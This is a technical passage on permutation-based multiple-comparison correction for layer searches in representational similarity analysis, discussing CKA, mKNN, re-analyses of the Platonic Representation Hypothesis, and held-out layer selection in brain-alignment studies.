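Westfall and Young described the method in a 1993 book on testing many hypotheses at once. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes their two versions of it. The maxT version estimates how often the largest test statistic would reach the observed value if there were no effect anywhere. The minP version first converts each statistic to a p-value and uses the smallest.

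*Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) credits Holmes and colleagues with introducing the permutation approach to brain imaging in 1996. To compare two groups, for example, researchers shuffle the group labels, recompute the whole map and record its highest value. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that the highest value is enough because at least one false positive occurs exactly when that value exceeds the threshold. That study also shuffles complete images, for the same reason that all layers of a network need the same shuffle.

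*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested the approach on real data. The researchers repeatedly split normal mice into two arbitrary groups and looked for differences in brain connectivity, so any difference they found was a false positive. Permutation always kept the share of maps with any false positive to the intended 5%. A method that assumes a smooth Gaussian random field produced false positives in 62% of comparisons when applied pixel by pixel. A variant based on the t-distribution could reach 5%, but it was sensitive to its assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are correlated much as neighbouring layers are, so the result is encouraging for layer searches, although the study didn't involve deep networks.

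*Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how, in imaging, the same shuffled maxima also give every voxel a corrected p-value. A researcher can likewise draw one threshold across a whole layer profile and mark the layers above it. But claiming that particular layers match requires a stronger guarantee than claiming that some layer does. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* explains that the Westfall-Young method in general controls errors only when no effect exists anywhere. It also controls them when some effects are real, provided those effects don't change the joint distribution of the unaffected tests' p-values. In a layer profile, a real match at layer 20 must therefore not change the joint distribution of chance scores at unrelated layers.

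Gröger and colleagues write that no earlier study of representational similarity had used the maxT method to correct a search over layers.

### Shuffling a hypothesis RDM

To test a hypothesis RDM, the researcher shuffles its rows and columns in the same order and leaves the network's RDMs unchanged. For example, a shuffle that swaps stimuli 3 and 7 swaps both their rows and their columns. The researcher then correlates the shuffled RDM with the network's RDM at every layer and keeps the highest correlation. Each shuffle must also repeat the rest of the original search. If that search tried three token positions and two distance measures, or refitted weights at each layer, every shuffled search must do the same.

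Shuffling the individual distances would be wrong, because distances that share a stimulus rise and fall together. For the earlier hypothesis with groups of 5 and 45 stimuli, it would reduce the standard deviation of the shuffled scores at one layer from 0.071 to 0.029. If the correctly shuffled scores are roughly normal, about a quarter of chance results would pass the resulting 5% threshold, even without a search over layers.

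*Null-calibrated similarity metrics via permutation testing*, the software package accompanying Gröger and colleagues' work, applies the same shuffle to all layers and accepts any scoring function. It shuffles the rows of activation tables, so it can't take a hypothesis RDM directly. A workaround is to supply a column of stimulus numbers in place of the second network, and a scoring function that looks up the predicted distances in the shuffled order.

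### Why the average shuffled correlation is zero

CKA has a positive chance level, but a correlation between RDMs does not. Write N_ij for the network's distance between stimuli i and j, H_ij for the predicted distance, and N̄ and H̄ for their averages over all pairs. After a shuffle π, the numerator of the Pearson correlation is

Σ (N_ij − N̄)(H_π(i)π(j) − H̄),

summed over all pairs. A random shuffle sends the pair (i, j) to every possible pair equally often, so the average of H_π(i)π(j) is H̄, and every term in the sum averages zero. The denominator never changes, since a shuffle only rearranges the same distances. The mean over all shuffles is therefore exactly zero, whatever the hypothesis or the network. The same holds for Spearman's ρ, which is a Pearson correlation between ranks.

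Gröger and colleagues report in their paper's appendix that RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width in their simulations. This contradicts their project page, which lists RSA among the scores whose chance level grows with width.

The earlier example with the numbers 3, 8, 10 and 16 can be checked by hand. There are 24 ways to reorder four stimuli but only three ways to divide them into two pairs, and each division comes from eight of the reorderings. At layer 20, dividing them by number of digits gives ρ = 0.83, grouping 3 with 10 and 8 with 16 gives 0, and grouping 3 with 16 and 8 with 10 gives −0.83. The average ρ over all reorderings is therefore zero. The best division occurs by chance a third of the time, so this hypothesis cannot get a p-value below 1/3 with any network. A hypothesis with two equal-sized categories needs at least eight stimuli, which can be divided in 35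 ways, to reach the 5% level.

Every hypothesis has a shuffled mean of zero at each layer, so differences between the shuffled maxima of two hypotheses come from the spread and shape of their shuffled distributions and from the dependence between layers.

### A higher score that fails its own threshold

Suppose a researcher tests both two-category hypotheses from the previous section, the balanced one (25 and 25 stimuli) and the unbalanced one (5 and 45). Over 32 layers, the best-layer score is 0.11 for the balanced hypothesis and 0.15 for the unbalanced one. The standard deviations below come from the variance formula in the previous section, with f_N = 0.3 at every layer. The thresholds and p-values assume that shuffled scores are normally distributed.

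| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Observed best-layer score | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation of shuffled scores at one layer | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 5% threshold, independent layers | 0.072 | 0.21 |
| p-value, independent layers, 999 shuffles | 0.001 | about 0.44 |
| 5% threshold, correlation 0.9 between all layers | 0.055 | 0.16 |
| p-value, correlation 0.9, 999 shuffles | 0.001 | about 0.07 |

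The unbalanced hypothesis has the higher score but fails its threshold in both cases, while the balanced one passes easily. The two hypotheses need separate thresholds because a shared threshold of 0.072, for example, would let the unbalanced one pass far too often.

In a real analysis, the thresholds should come from the shuffled maxima rather than a normal distribution, because the maxima include any skew in the shuffled scores. If the network's distances reflected only one direction of variation and the layers were independent, this skew would raise the balanced hypothesis's threshold to about 0.15, and its score of 0.11 would fail.

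Testing several hypotheses adds a second search. If a researcher runs five independent tests at the 5% level, each of a hypothesis unrelated to the network, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a paper on pooling brain scans from many studies, recommends correcting for the number of hypotheses as well as the number of brain locations. A researcher can do this by using the same shuffles for every hypothesis and taking the maximum over both layers and hypotheses, after putting the scores on a common scale.

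### When to standardise each layer

The raw maximum works poorly if some layers get much higher scores by chance than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA over all shuffles as √(PR_A · PR_B)/(n − 1), where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions a layer's activations effectively spread over. Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the threshold for a maximum over layers lies near the largest of these averages.

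For example, suppose we use 101 stimuli to compare two layers of one network with a layer of another whose participation ratio is 25. An early layer with a participation ratio of 4 has a chance CKA of 0.10, and a late layer with a ratio of 64 has a chance CKA of 0.40. If the observed scores are 0.30 and 0.41, the early layer is far above chance and the late layer is barely above it. The test uses only the maximum, which is the late layer's 0.41, so the result would probably not be significant.

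Standardising the scores at each layer solves this. The researcher subtracts the average of that layer's shuffled scores, divides by their standard deviation, and then takes the maximum across layers. Every shuffled search must go through the same steps. To keep the rank argument exact, the averages and standard deviations should include the observed score as well as the shuffled ones.

Correlations between RDMs don't need their averages subtracted, but their spread can still vary by layer. For the unbalanced hypothesis above, the standard deviation is 0.04 at a layer with f_N = 0.1 and 0.10 at a layer with f_N = 0.6. If the first layer scored 0.15 and the second 0.20, the raw maximum would pick the second, even though its score is only 2.0 standard deviations above zero and the first layer's is 3.5.

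Some scores need little or no standardising. Shi and colleagues show that, at every layer, a version of CKA without self-similarities has an average of zero over all shuffles and a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))). The chance level of mKNN with k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at every layer.

Standardising works less well when some layers have skewed shuffled scores. Gröger and colleagues found that standardised CKA behaved badly in very wide layers for this reason. The p-value for the maximum remains valid, but the most skewed layers can largely determine the threshold. The minP version avoids this by converting each layer's score to a p-value, which puts layers with different distributions on the same scale, but it needs more shuffles. With 200 shuffles, no layer can have a p-value below 1/201, and with 32 independent layers about 30 of the 201 searches would reach that value in at least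 one layer. Even the best possible result would therefore have a corrected p-value of about 0.15, compared with about 0.03 for 999 shuffles.

Researchers should decide whether to standardise before looking at the results, because the choice can change which layer counts as the best. A standardised maximum picks the layer whose score stands out most from chance, which may not be the highest-scoring layer that a raw maximum picks.

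### Stimuli that come in groups

The rank argument requires stimuli to be interchangeable if there is no true match. Sentences built from templates usually aren't interchangeable, because the network may place all sentences from one template close together, whatever the hypothesis predicts. Consecutive brain scans pose a similar problem because each resembles the one before. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* notes that researchers then can't shuffle scans within a person, and have to treat people as the interchangeable units in a group analysis.

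For grouped stimuli, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, either within groups or of whole groups. The right choice depends on the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher puts the same five nouns into each of ten templates to test a hypothesis about them. Shuffling the nouns within each template keeps the differences between templates and breaks only the link to the hypothesis. The average shuffled correlation may no longer be zero, because a restricted shuffle doesn't send a pair of stimuli to every other pair equally often.

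If the hypothesis is instead about the templates, for example that five are polite and five rude, the researcher should shuffle whole templates. Shuffling the 50 sentences freely would treat them as 50 separate pieces of evidence when there are only ten, and the threshold would usually be too low. Adding sentences doesn't help if there are too few templates. With 400 sentences from two polite and two rude templates, there are only three ways to divide the templates into pairs, so the p-value can't fall below 1/3, just as with the four numbers.

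### Passing the test and beating a rival

A hypothesis passes if its score is higher than a search over layers would find if the hypothesis and the network were unrelated, which can be very easy. Lepori and McCoy's null hypothesis about BERT used random nouns but still had a correlation of 0.440, presumably because it contained the right verb. With 200 freely shuffled sentences, the standard deviation of the shuffled correlation can't exceed about 0.07, so this deliberately wrong hypothesis would almost certainly pass. The score could also reflect something the researcher didn't intend, such as sentence length, that happens to vary with the predicted distances.

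If one hypothesis passes and its rival fails, that also doesn't show that the first fits better. In the table above, the unbalanced hypothesis may have the better fit, but five stimuli in its smaller category are too few to tell. Choosing between the two hypotheses requires testing the difference between their scores.

Ranking hypotheses by the rescaled score isn't fair either. The formula uses the highest possible score, which is below 1 for some hypotheses. With 50 stimuli and no ties among the network's distances, Spearman's ρ can reach only about 0.87 for the balanced hypothesis and 0.67 for the unbalanced one. When the maximum is unknown, Gröger and colleagues recommend reporting the excess over the threshold without rescaling.

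But even the excess penalises the noisier hypothesis. Suppose both hypotheses have a true score of 0.50 at one layer and no match elsewhere. Noise will almost never lift another layer above 0.50, so the search inflates neither score. Subtracting the thresholds for independent layers still leaves about 0.43 for the balanced hypothesis and 0.29 for the noisier, unbalanced one.

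## Corrected maxima in pretrained vision and language models

The main test case for correcting a layer maximum is the claim by Huh and colleagues that networks converge as they grow. They compared vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, scoring each pair of models by the highest mKNN, with ten neighbours, over all pairs of layers. They found that more capable language models matched the vision models better.

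Shi and colleagues point out that the claim goes further than this evidence. mKNN measures only which stimuli lie close together, whereas the idealised networks in Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument match on all the distances between stimuli. CKA comes closer to testing this because it depends on every pairwise similarity. Raw CKA between vision and language models also rises with capability, but the dispute is about whether that rise is real.

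### Re-scoring 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 picture-caption pairs, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some vision models were trained on labelled images, others on images alone or images with text. For each model pair, they took the best score over all pairs of layers, applied the max-statistic correction with 500 shuffles, and rescaled the result.

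They measured the trend by correlating the score with the language model's place in Huh and colleagues' ranking by language performance, over all the pairs.

| Score | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

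For linear CKA, the share of the variation in scores associated with capability fell from 74% to 20%. Gröger and colleagues describe the trend as largely gone, which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. That correlation is also less precise than 204 pairs would suggest, because the pairs contain only 12 language models. The size of the drop also depends on the vision models: on the 48 pairs that involve the DINOv2 family, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The overall pattern held when Gröger and colleagues replaced the ranking with a continuous measure of language performance, and when they set the threshold at 1% or 10% instead of 5%.

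After the correction, all 204 pairs of models passed the test for relatedness on both CKA and mKNN, most of them with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. The correction did change the relation between the score and capability, but the rise in mKNN, which was Huh and colleagues' evidence, barely changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which stimuli are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

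### How much of the drop comes from width and how much from depth

Gröger and colleagues attribute the lost trend to width and depth together and don't estimate how much each contributes. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the 204 pairs alone can't separate the two effects. Other results in the paper show that width has an effect of its own. In one test, Gröger and colleagues compared only the last layers of vision models from the same family, which removed the search over layers. The chance threshold for CKA still rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

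Width inflates CKA even when there is a real match. Two sets of normally distributed activations that share half their variance have a true CKA of 0.25, but Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of stimuli, their measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. The measured value is roughly (0.25 + w)/(1 + w), where w is the width divided by the number of stimuli, and the chance level is w/(1 + w). At w = 1, the measured CKA is 0.63 and chance is 0.50. At w = 8, the top of the range in the 204 pairs, the measured CKA is 0.92 and chance is 0.89.

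Subtracting the chance level and dividing by 1 minus the chance level removes this distortion, giving 0.25 in both cases. For a single pair of layers of this simple kind, the corrected score is therefore both a valid test and a good estimate of the true match.

Depth matters in two ways. The more familiar is that a deeper model offers more chances for a lucky score, but this effect is small with 1,024 stimuli. By the formula in the previous section, the shuffled scores of unbiased CKA have a standard deviation of only 0.0014 at every pair of layers. If they were normal and independent, the 5% threshold for the best of 3,000 pairs would be about 0.006 above the average. Strongly skewed scores might raise that to 0.02. For mKNN, going from 300 pairs of layers to 3,000 would raise the threshold by less than 0.001 if each stimulus contributed independently.

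A deeper model also has more layers, any of which may have a high chance level. According to Gröger and colleagues, this compounds the problem of width, which gives every pair of layers some chance similarity, because the maximum is then taken over more pairs.

Unbiased CKA can't be used to split the drop between width and depth. This version of the score removes the chance level by a formula before any shuffling, and its raw trend is 0.65, compared with 0.86 for linear CKA. The correction then takes unbiased CKA to −0.01, well below the 0.45 that remains for linear CKA. Crediting width with the first 0.21 and depth with everything after it would therefore give a total larger than linear CKA's whole drop. It is also hard to see how a threshold of 0.02 or less could remove a trend of 0.65, unless the scores were tiny or hardly differed between models. Shi and colleagues found almost no change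 when they corrected the same kind of score. They measured trends within one family of language models at a time, whereas Gröger and colleagues pooled all the families, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### The layer that sets the threshold

CKA compares two layers using their tables of similarities between stimuli, A and B. It multiplies the tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the tables' Frobenius norms. The diagonal of each table contains each stimulus's similarity to itself, and the sum of the diagonal is written tr A or tr B. Because CKA first subtracts the mean activation, every row of each table sums to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −tr A in one table and −tr B in the other.

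Shi and colleagues use this to derive the formula quoted in the previous section for the average CKA after a random shuffle of n stimuli:

1. An average diagonal entry of the shuffled B is tr B/n.
2. An average entry off the diagonal is −tr B/(n(n − 1)).
3. Multiplying these by the matching totals in A gives tr A · tr B/n + tr A · tr B/(n(n − 1)), which simplifies to tr A · tr B/(n − 1).
4. Shuffling leaves the sizes ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ unchanged, so dividing by them gives the average CKA.

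The result is

average shuffled CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B)/(n − 1), where PR_A = (tr A)²/‖A‖².

PR is the participation ratio, or effective dimension. If a layer's activations vary equally in ten directions, the PR is 10. If one direction carries 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, the PR is 1.2. A layer's width limits its effective dimension but doesn't determine it, so a wide layer can still have a low chance level.

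Shi and colleagues confirmed in all four language-model families they studied that the threshold for a corrected maximum follows the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if a different pair has the best real match.

This can reverse the order of two model pairs. Say that a small language model reaches a CKA of 0.30 with some vision model and a large one reaches 0.35, with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25:

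| | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best raw CKA | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Threshold for the maximum | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Corrected score | 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 | 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 |

The large model has the higher raw score and the lower corrected one. With the other numbers fixed, the order reverses once its threshold passes 0.164. Shi and colleagues prove the general condition. For a score with a maximum of 1, writing s for the raw scores and c for the thresholds, correction puts the first pair ahead of the second if s₁ is above c₁ and

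(1 − s₁)(1 − c₂) < (1 − s₂)(1 − c₁).

If the second pair has the higher raw score, this can happen only when the threshold rises by more than the score. In the example, the threshold rises by 0.15 and the score by 0.05.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on the chance level of the layers that produced the 0.35. If that level is 0.25, then 0.13 is a fair estimate and the large model does match less well. If it is 0.10, a fair estimate is 0.25/0.90, or 0.28, and the large model still leads. The maximum and its threshold aren't enough to tell which case applies.

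The problem hardly arises with mKNN and unbiased CKA, because their chance levels are the same at every layer. When two model pairs have the same highest chance level, correction can't reverse their order unless their raw scores are nearly equal. So even though the mKNN trend remains after correction, this doesn't by itself show that neighbourhoods converge and overall arrangements don't, because the correction could have overturned only the trend in overall arrangements.

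### Size trends in four model families

Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models, using the same 17 vision models and the same kind of correction as Gröger and colleagues. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, then averaged these correlations across the vision models.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Raw CKA trend | Corrected CKA trend |
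|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the three families where the trend vanished or turned negative, the highest chance level (the threshold) grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by 0.0063. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, these trends amount to increases of about 0.16 in the score and 0.04 in the threshold. The trends of mKNN and unbiased CKA changed by 0.06 or less in every family.

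The BLOOMZ result came before the theory, but for the other three families, Shi and colleagues recorded forecasts of the thresholds before they computed any score for the new models, using only each model's own activations. Combined with the raw scores, these forecasts implied a definite order after correction in 352 of 357 comparisons between Pythia models and in 30 of 34 comparisons involving the largest OpenLLaMA model, and all of those orders were correct.

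Two other predictions failed. Shi and colleagues had expected correction to lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.04. This failure is only weak evidence against the theory, under which a trend survives correction when the raw score grows more than the threshold.

The second failure is a bigger problem for their reply. On LLaMA-1 they also corrected each pair of layers by its own threshold before taking the maximum, so that one layer's chance level wouldn't count against another layer's match. They expected the trend to stay positive, but it was −0.88. Taking the maximum last inflates the scores of deeper models, so it should have helped the larger ones. In this family, the best match relative to its own chance level does seem to shrink with size, as Gröger and colleagues' reading would suggest.

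The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is weak. Shi and colleagues had only three model sizes in each family, which can be ranked in six ways, so no trend in either family can have a p-value below 1/6. Without ties, the rank correlation for each vision model can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Averaging over 17 vision models makes −0.85 look more precise than it is, because all 17 are compared with the same three language models. Depth and width also grow with size in these families, so the results can't show which of the three causes the change.

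Shi and colleagues also compared the models without taking a maximum, using layers fixed in advance: the layer halfway through each network and the last layer. With Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the corrected CKA trend stayed positive at both depths in all four families. A corrected maximum can therefore miss a trend that is present at particular depths. Shi and colleagues call the question of global convergence open, which seems right, because a positive trend at two depths in four families is far from enough to establish the general claim.

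Preprocessing can reverse these trends. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large activation values, so that a few extreme values don't dominate the distances, and then scale each list of activations to length 1. Shi and colleagues tried leaving out the cap for the BLOOMZ models at mid depth. With the cap, and with the average shuffled score subtracted, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without the cap, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This is one model family at one depth, but the change is larger than any the correction produced, and it also reverses the mKNN trend, which both sides of the dispute rely on.

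### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. mKNN looks at local structure and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at the whole set of stimuli and depends on how similar each pair is. The contrast between them might therefore reflect the difference between local and global structure or between relations and distances.

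To separate these, You and colleagues used a global score that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the stimuli without forming a loop. For 1,024 stimuli, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two layers have in common. If the stimuli fall into two distant clusters, the ten nearest neighbours of every stimulus may all lie in its own cluster, but the tree must include a link between the clusters.

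When the same correction was applied to the best layer pair for the same 204 pairs of models, again with 500 shuffles, all 204 passed for both mKNN and tree overlap. Both corrected scores generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968. A changing chance level can't explain the tree result, because each link has a 2/n chance of landing on a link in the other tree after a shuffle, which makes the chance level about 0.002 for every pair of layers.

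You et al. conclude that convergence extends from local neighbourhoods to global structure. Shi et al. show that the minimum spanning tree is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it always contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In their own measurements on 2,047 stimuli, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by a vision model and a language model, so most of the tree result repeats the finding about nearest neighbours. The remaining links, which join separate groups, also overlapped more than chance in at least 93% of pairs. But it is unclear whether that overlap grows with model size. In BLOOMZ, the trend at the last layer was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.23.

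The second half of the study by You and colleagues concerns distances. They kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the two models agreed on its length. After dividing each model's distances by a typical large distance, the weight is

exp(−|log(distance in one model/distance in the other)|/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, as 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and as almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

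| τ | Weighted mKNN, share of unweighted score | Weighted tree overlap, share of unweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The weights can only reduce the scores, so lower scores are inevitable. The rise in scores with model size also flattened as τ shrank, for both neighbours and tree links, which is more informative. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. Their results support the view of Gröger et al. that models agree on which stimuli are close but not on how close they are.

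This is better evidence for that view than Gröger and colleagues had. They used CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel and found raw scores close to 1 and corrected scores close to 0, with most pairs of models failing the test. But with a kernel that narrow, two stimuli have a similarity near zero unless they almost coincide (about 0.000004 at a distance of 0.5). Each stimulus then resembles only itself, so reordering the stimuli barely changes either similarity table, and the chance level given by Shi and colleagues' formula is close to 1. Even a good match in local distances could have scored only slightly above chance.

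### Why a valid test can rank matches unfairly

The distance above the threshold is an unreliable measure of how good a match is, because it also depends on things unrelated to the match. None of the objections by Shi and colleagues affects the p-values, which remain valid whichever layer sets the threshold.

The number of stimuli affects both the match score and its chance level. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, and the chance level fell from 0.039 to 0.0006. For the same models, the excess over chance therefore shrank from 0.052 to 0.008, while the ratio to chance grew from 2.3 to 14.

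In a comparison with a hypothesis RDM, the average shuffled correlation is always zero, so a rising chance level can't reverse a ranking as it does for CKA. But the threshold depends largely on the layers where shuffled scores vary most. For example, the earlier hypothesis that divides 50 stimuli into groups of 5 and 45 could be tested on two networks with 32 layers each. The shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.043 at every layer of network A and at half the layers of network B. In the other half of network B's layers, a few stimuli lie far from all the rest, which raises the standard deviation to 0.10. In both networks, the hypothesis has a best score of 0.35, at a layer where the standard deviation is 0.043.

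If shuffled scores are normal and independent across layers, the 5% threshold is about 0.13 for network A and 0.27 for network B. The best score then exceeds the threshold by 0.22 in A and 0.08 in B, even though the best score and the noise at the best-matching layer are the same in both. The difference comes entirely from network B's other layers, which raise its threshold.

Standardising the scores at each layer solves this problem. The best match is then 8 standard deviations above chance in both networks, with a threshold of about 2.9 in each. But the standardised scores can't be used to rank different hypotheses. A hypothesis with two groups of 25 has a shuffled standard deviation of 0.028 at the same layer, so a correlation of 0.35 would put it nearly 13 standard deviations above chance. It would rank far ahead of the hypothesis with groups of 5 and 45, even though both have the same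 correlation with the network.

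## Re-analyses that choose the layer on held-out data

Held-out layer selection needs no threshold. A researcher finds the layer where a hypothesis fits best on one part of the data, then reports the fit at that layer on another part. Noise in the first part can still lead to the wrong layer, but it can't inflate the reported score, because the score comes from the second part, whose noise didn't affect the choice.

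With one hypothesis RDM, one language model and 50 sentences, the procedure could go like this:

1. Divide the sentences at random into five groups, or folds, of ten.
2. Set one fold aside. Using only the distances among the other 40 sentences, correlate the hypothesis with every layer and note the best one.
3. At that layer, correlate the hypothesis with the network using only the distances among the ten sentences set aside.
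4. Do the same for the other four folds and average the five scores.
5. Repeat with new random folds, so that the result depends less on one division.

As with shuffling, step 2 has to repeat the whole search, including any choice of token position, distance measure or mixture weights. The folds should be the same for all rival hypotheses, but the selected layer can differ between them.

If the hypothesis is unrelated to the network, its held-out score averages zero, as it would at a single layer fixed in advance. CKA still needs a correction for its chance level, because holding out data removes only the inflation from searching over layers. That level rises with fewer stimuli. For two unrelated layers with 1,024 dimensions, it would go from 0.89 on 128 stimuli to 0.98 on a held-out fifth of them.

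### People, stimuli or scanning runs

In a brain study, a layer can score well by chance because the brain measurements are noisy or because the stimuli happen to suit it. Choosing the layer using data from some people and scoring it on data from others protects against measurement noise and the quirks of individual brains. It doesn't protect against a chance fit to the stimuli, since both groups saw the same ones.

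Holding out stimuli protects against picking a layer that matches best only by chance on the stimuli used to choose it. It also protects against much of the measurement noise, because researchers measure the response to each stimulus separately. But the people stay the same, so the result may not carry over to others. Some studies instead hold out scanning runs, with the same people and stimuli in both parts, which protects only against noise that differs from run to run.

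When a hypothesis is about a single network, the researcher has to hold out stimuli, because there are no people to hold out and running the same sentence through the network again gives the same activations, with no measurement noise. The researcher could instead hold out copies of the network that started training from different random weights, but that would test whether the choice of layer carries over to new copies, not to new sentences.

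### Whole stimuli rather than pairs

Holding out a random fifth of the distances in an RDM is tempting because it leaves far more test data than holding out a fifth of the stimuli. For example, 165 stimuli form 13,530 pairs, a fifth of which is 2,706. If the researcher holds out 33 stimuli instead, only 528 pairs consist of two held-out stimuli. Another 8,646 consist of two of the 132 stimuli used for selection, and the remaining 4,356 have one of each.

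Held-out pairs still share stimuli with the selection data, so the two aren't independent. A random split puts about four fifths of each sentence's distances in the selection data and one fifth in the test data. If the network represents one sentence oddly, that can both determine which layer is selected and raise the test score at that layer.

How much this matters depends on the hypothesis. The table below applies the variance formula from the theory section to two hypotheses unrelated to the network, each of which divides 50 stimuli into categories. It assumes normal noise, independent across 32 layers, with f_N = 0.3 as before.

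| What the researcher holds out | Inflation left, categories of 25 and 25 | Inflation left, categories of 5 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A random fifth of the pairs | none | 0.12 |
| A fifth of the stimuli | none | none |

Holding out pairs removes the inflation for the balanced hypothesis but leaves most of it for the unbalanced one, so the comparison between them would be less fair than if the researcher had held out nothing. Pairs that join a test stimulus to a selection stimulus partly bring back the same problem, so the safe choice is to score only pairs of test stimuli.

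A random fold of ten stimuli has a 31% chance of containing none of the five in the small category. The hypothesis then predicts the same distance for every pair in the fold, so the correlation is undefined. Spreading each category evenly over the folds avoids this.

### A brain study that held out people

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* provides the clearest measurement of the inflation. Ismayilzada and colleagues used brain scans of 170 people who thought up creative uses for everyday objects, and dropped eight of them while cleaning the data. They gave the same instructions and object names to language models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The results below concern the default mode network, a set of brain regions that earlier research links to creative thought.

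For each person and layer, Ismayilzada and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the brain's RDM and the layer's. They divided this correlation by a noise ceiling, the correlation between that person's RDM and the average RDM of everyone else. A score of 0.5 means the layer matches a person half as well as the average of the other people does. Each model's score was the median across people at its best layer.

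Larger models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 between score and parameter count across 24 models. But larger models also had more layers (parameter count and layer count had a correlation of 0.94), so picking the best layer from a larger set could have produced the trend. To check this, the researchers divided the people into five folds, chose the layer with the highest median score in four of them, and scored the fifth at that layer. They averaged the results over 20 random divisions.

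Choosing the layer on held-out data lowered the scores by a median of 0.13, or 33% of the ordinary best-layer score. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, lost nearly all of its apparent match, falling from 0.278 to 0.011. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest, fell only from 0.565 to 0.557.

Deeper models' scores dropped less when the layer was chosen on held-out data (the correlation between number of layers and size of drop was −0.48), so the number of layers was not the main cause of the inflation. The deeper models in this set tend to match the brain better, and searching over layers inflates the score little when one layer is clearly the best. In a model like Gemma-3-270M, where no layer matches reliably, the best layer's score is mostly noise.

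The search had therefore raised the small models' scores more than the large models', which tends to hide an advantage for larger models. With held-out scores, the correlation between score and size was 0.56. The gap in score between the smallest and the largest model nearly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.55, but a wider gap need not raise the correlation, which measures how consistently scores rise with size, not how steeply.

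Ismayilzada and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.81 between a model's loss and its held-out score, which they take as evidence that inflation depends on whether a model has a reliable peak. That explanation is probably right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The loss is the ordinary score minus the held-out score, so any random error that lowers the held-out score also raises the loss. Even if the ordinary and held-out scores were unrelated and equally variable, the loss would still correlate at −0.71 with the held-out score.

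Only part of the drop is inflation in the strict sense of overstating the best layer's true score. When noise leads to a layer that isn't the best one, that also lowers the held-out score. The drop from a best-layer score to a held-out score measures the gap to the chosen layer's true score. As in Smith and Winkler's example, that gap is larger than the gap to the best layer's true score, so the ordinary scores may have overstated the models' best layers by less than 0.13.

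### What the held-out people could not correct

The people in the held-out fold saw the same 46 objects as everyone else, about 23 each in the creative task. Suppose that a layer's RDM over these objects is unrelated to the brain's, and that in each RDM 30% of the variance comes from some objects being farther from the rest. By the variance formula, the correlation between the two RDMs would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, even with perfect brain measurements. Scanning more people wouldn't reduce it. A search over layers can therefore select a layer that matches the brain's RDM by chance on these objects, and the same chance match raises the layer's score in the held-out people.

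The check also left out the choice between reading each model at the last token of the prompt and averaging over all tokens. The study's two main trends relate brain match to model size, with a correlation of 0.55 at the last token, and to how creative a model's own answers are, using the average over tokens. Each trend is weaker with the other method. Correcting for the three relationships that the study treats as primary gives p-values of 0.016 for size and 0.036 for creativity. Counting both methods would double the number of tests and raise these to about 0.03 and 0.07, so only the trend with size would remain significant. The study recalculated only the trend with size from held-out scores.

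### An audio study that held out stimuli

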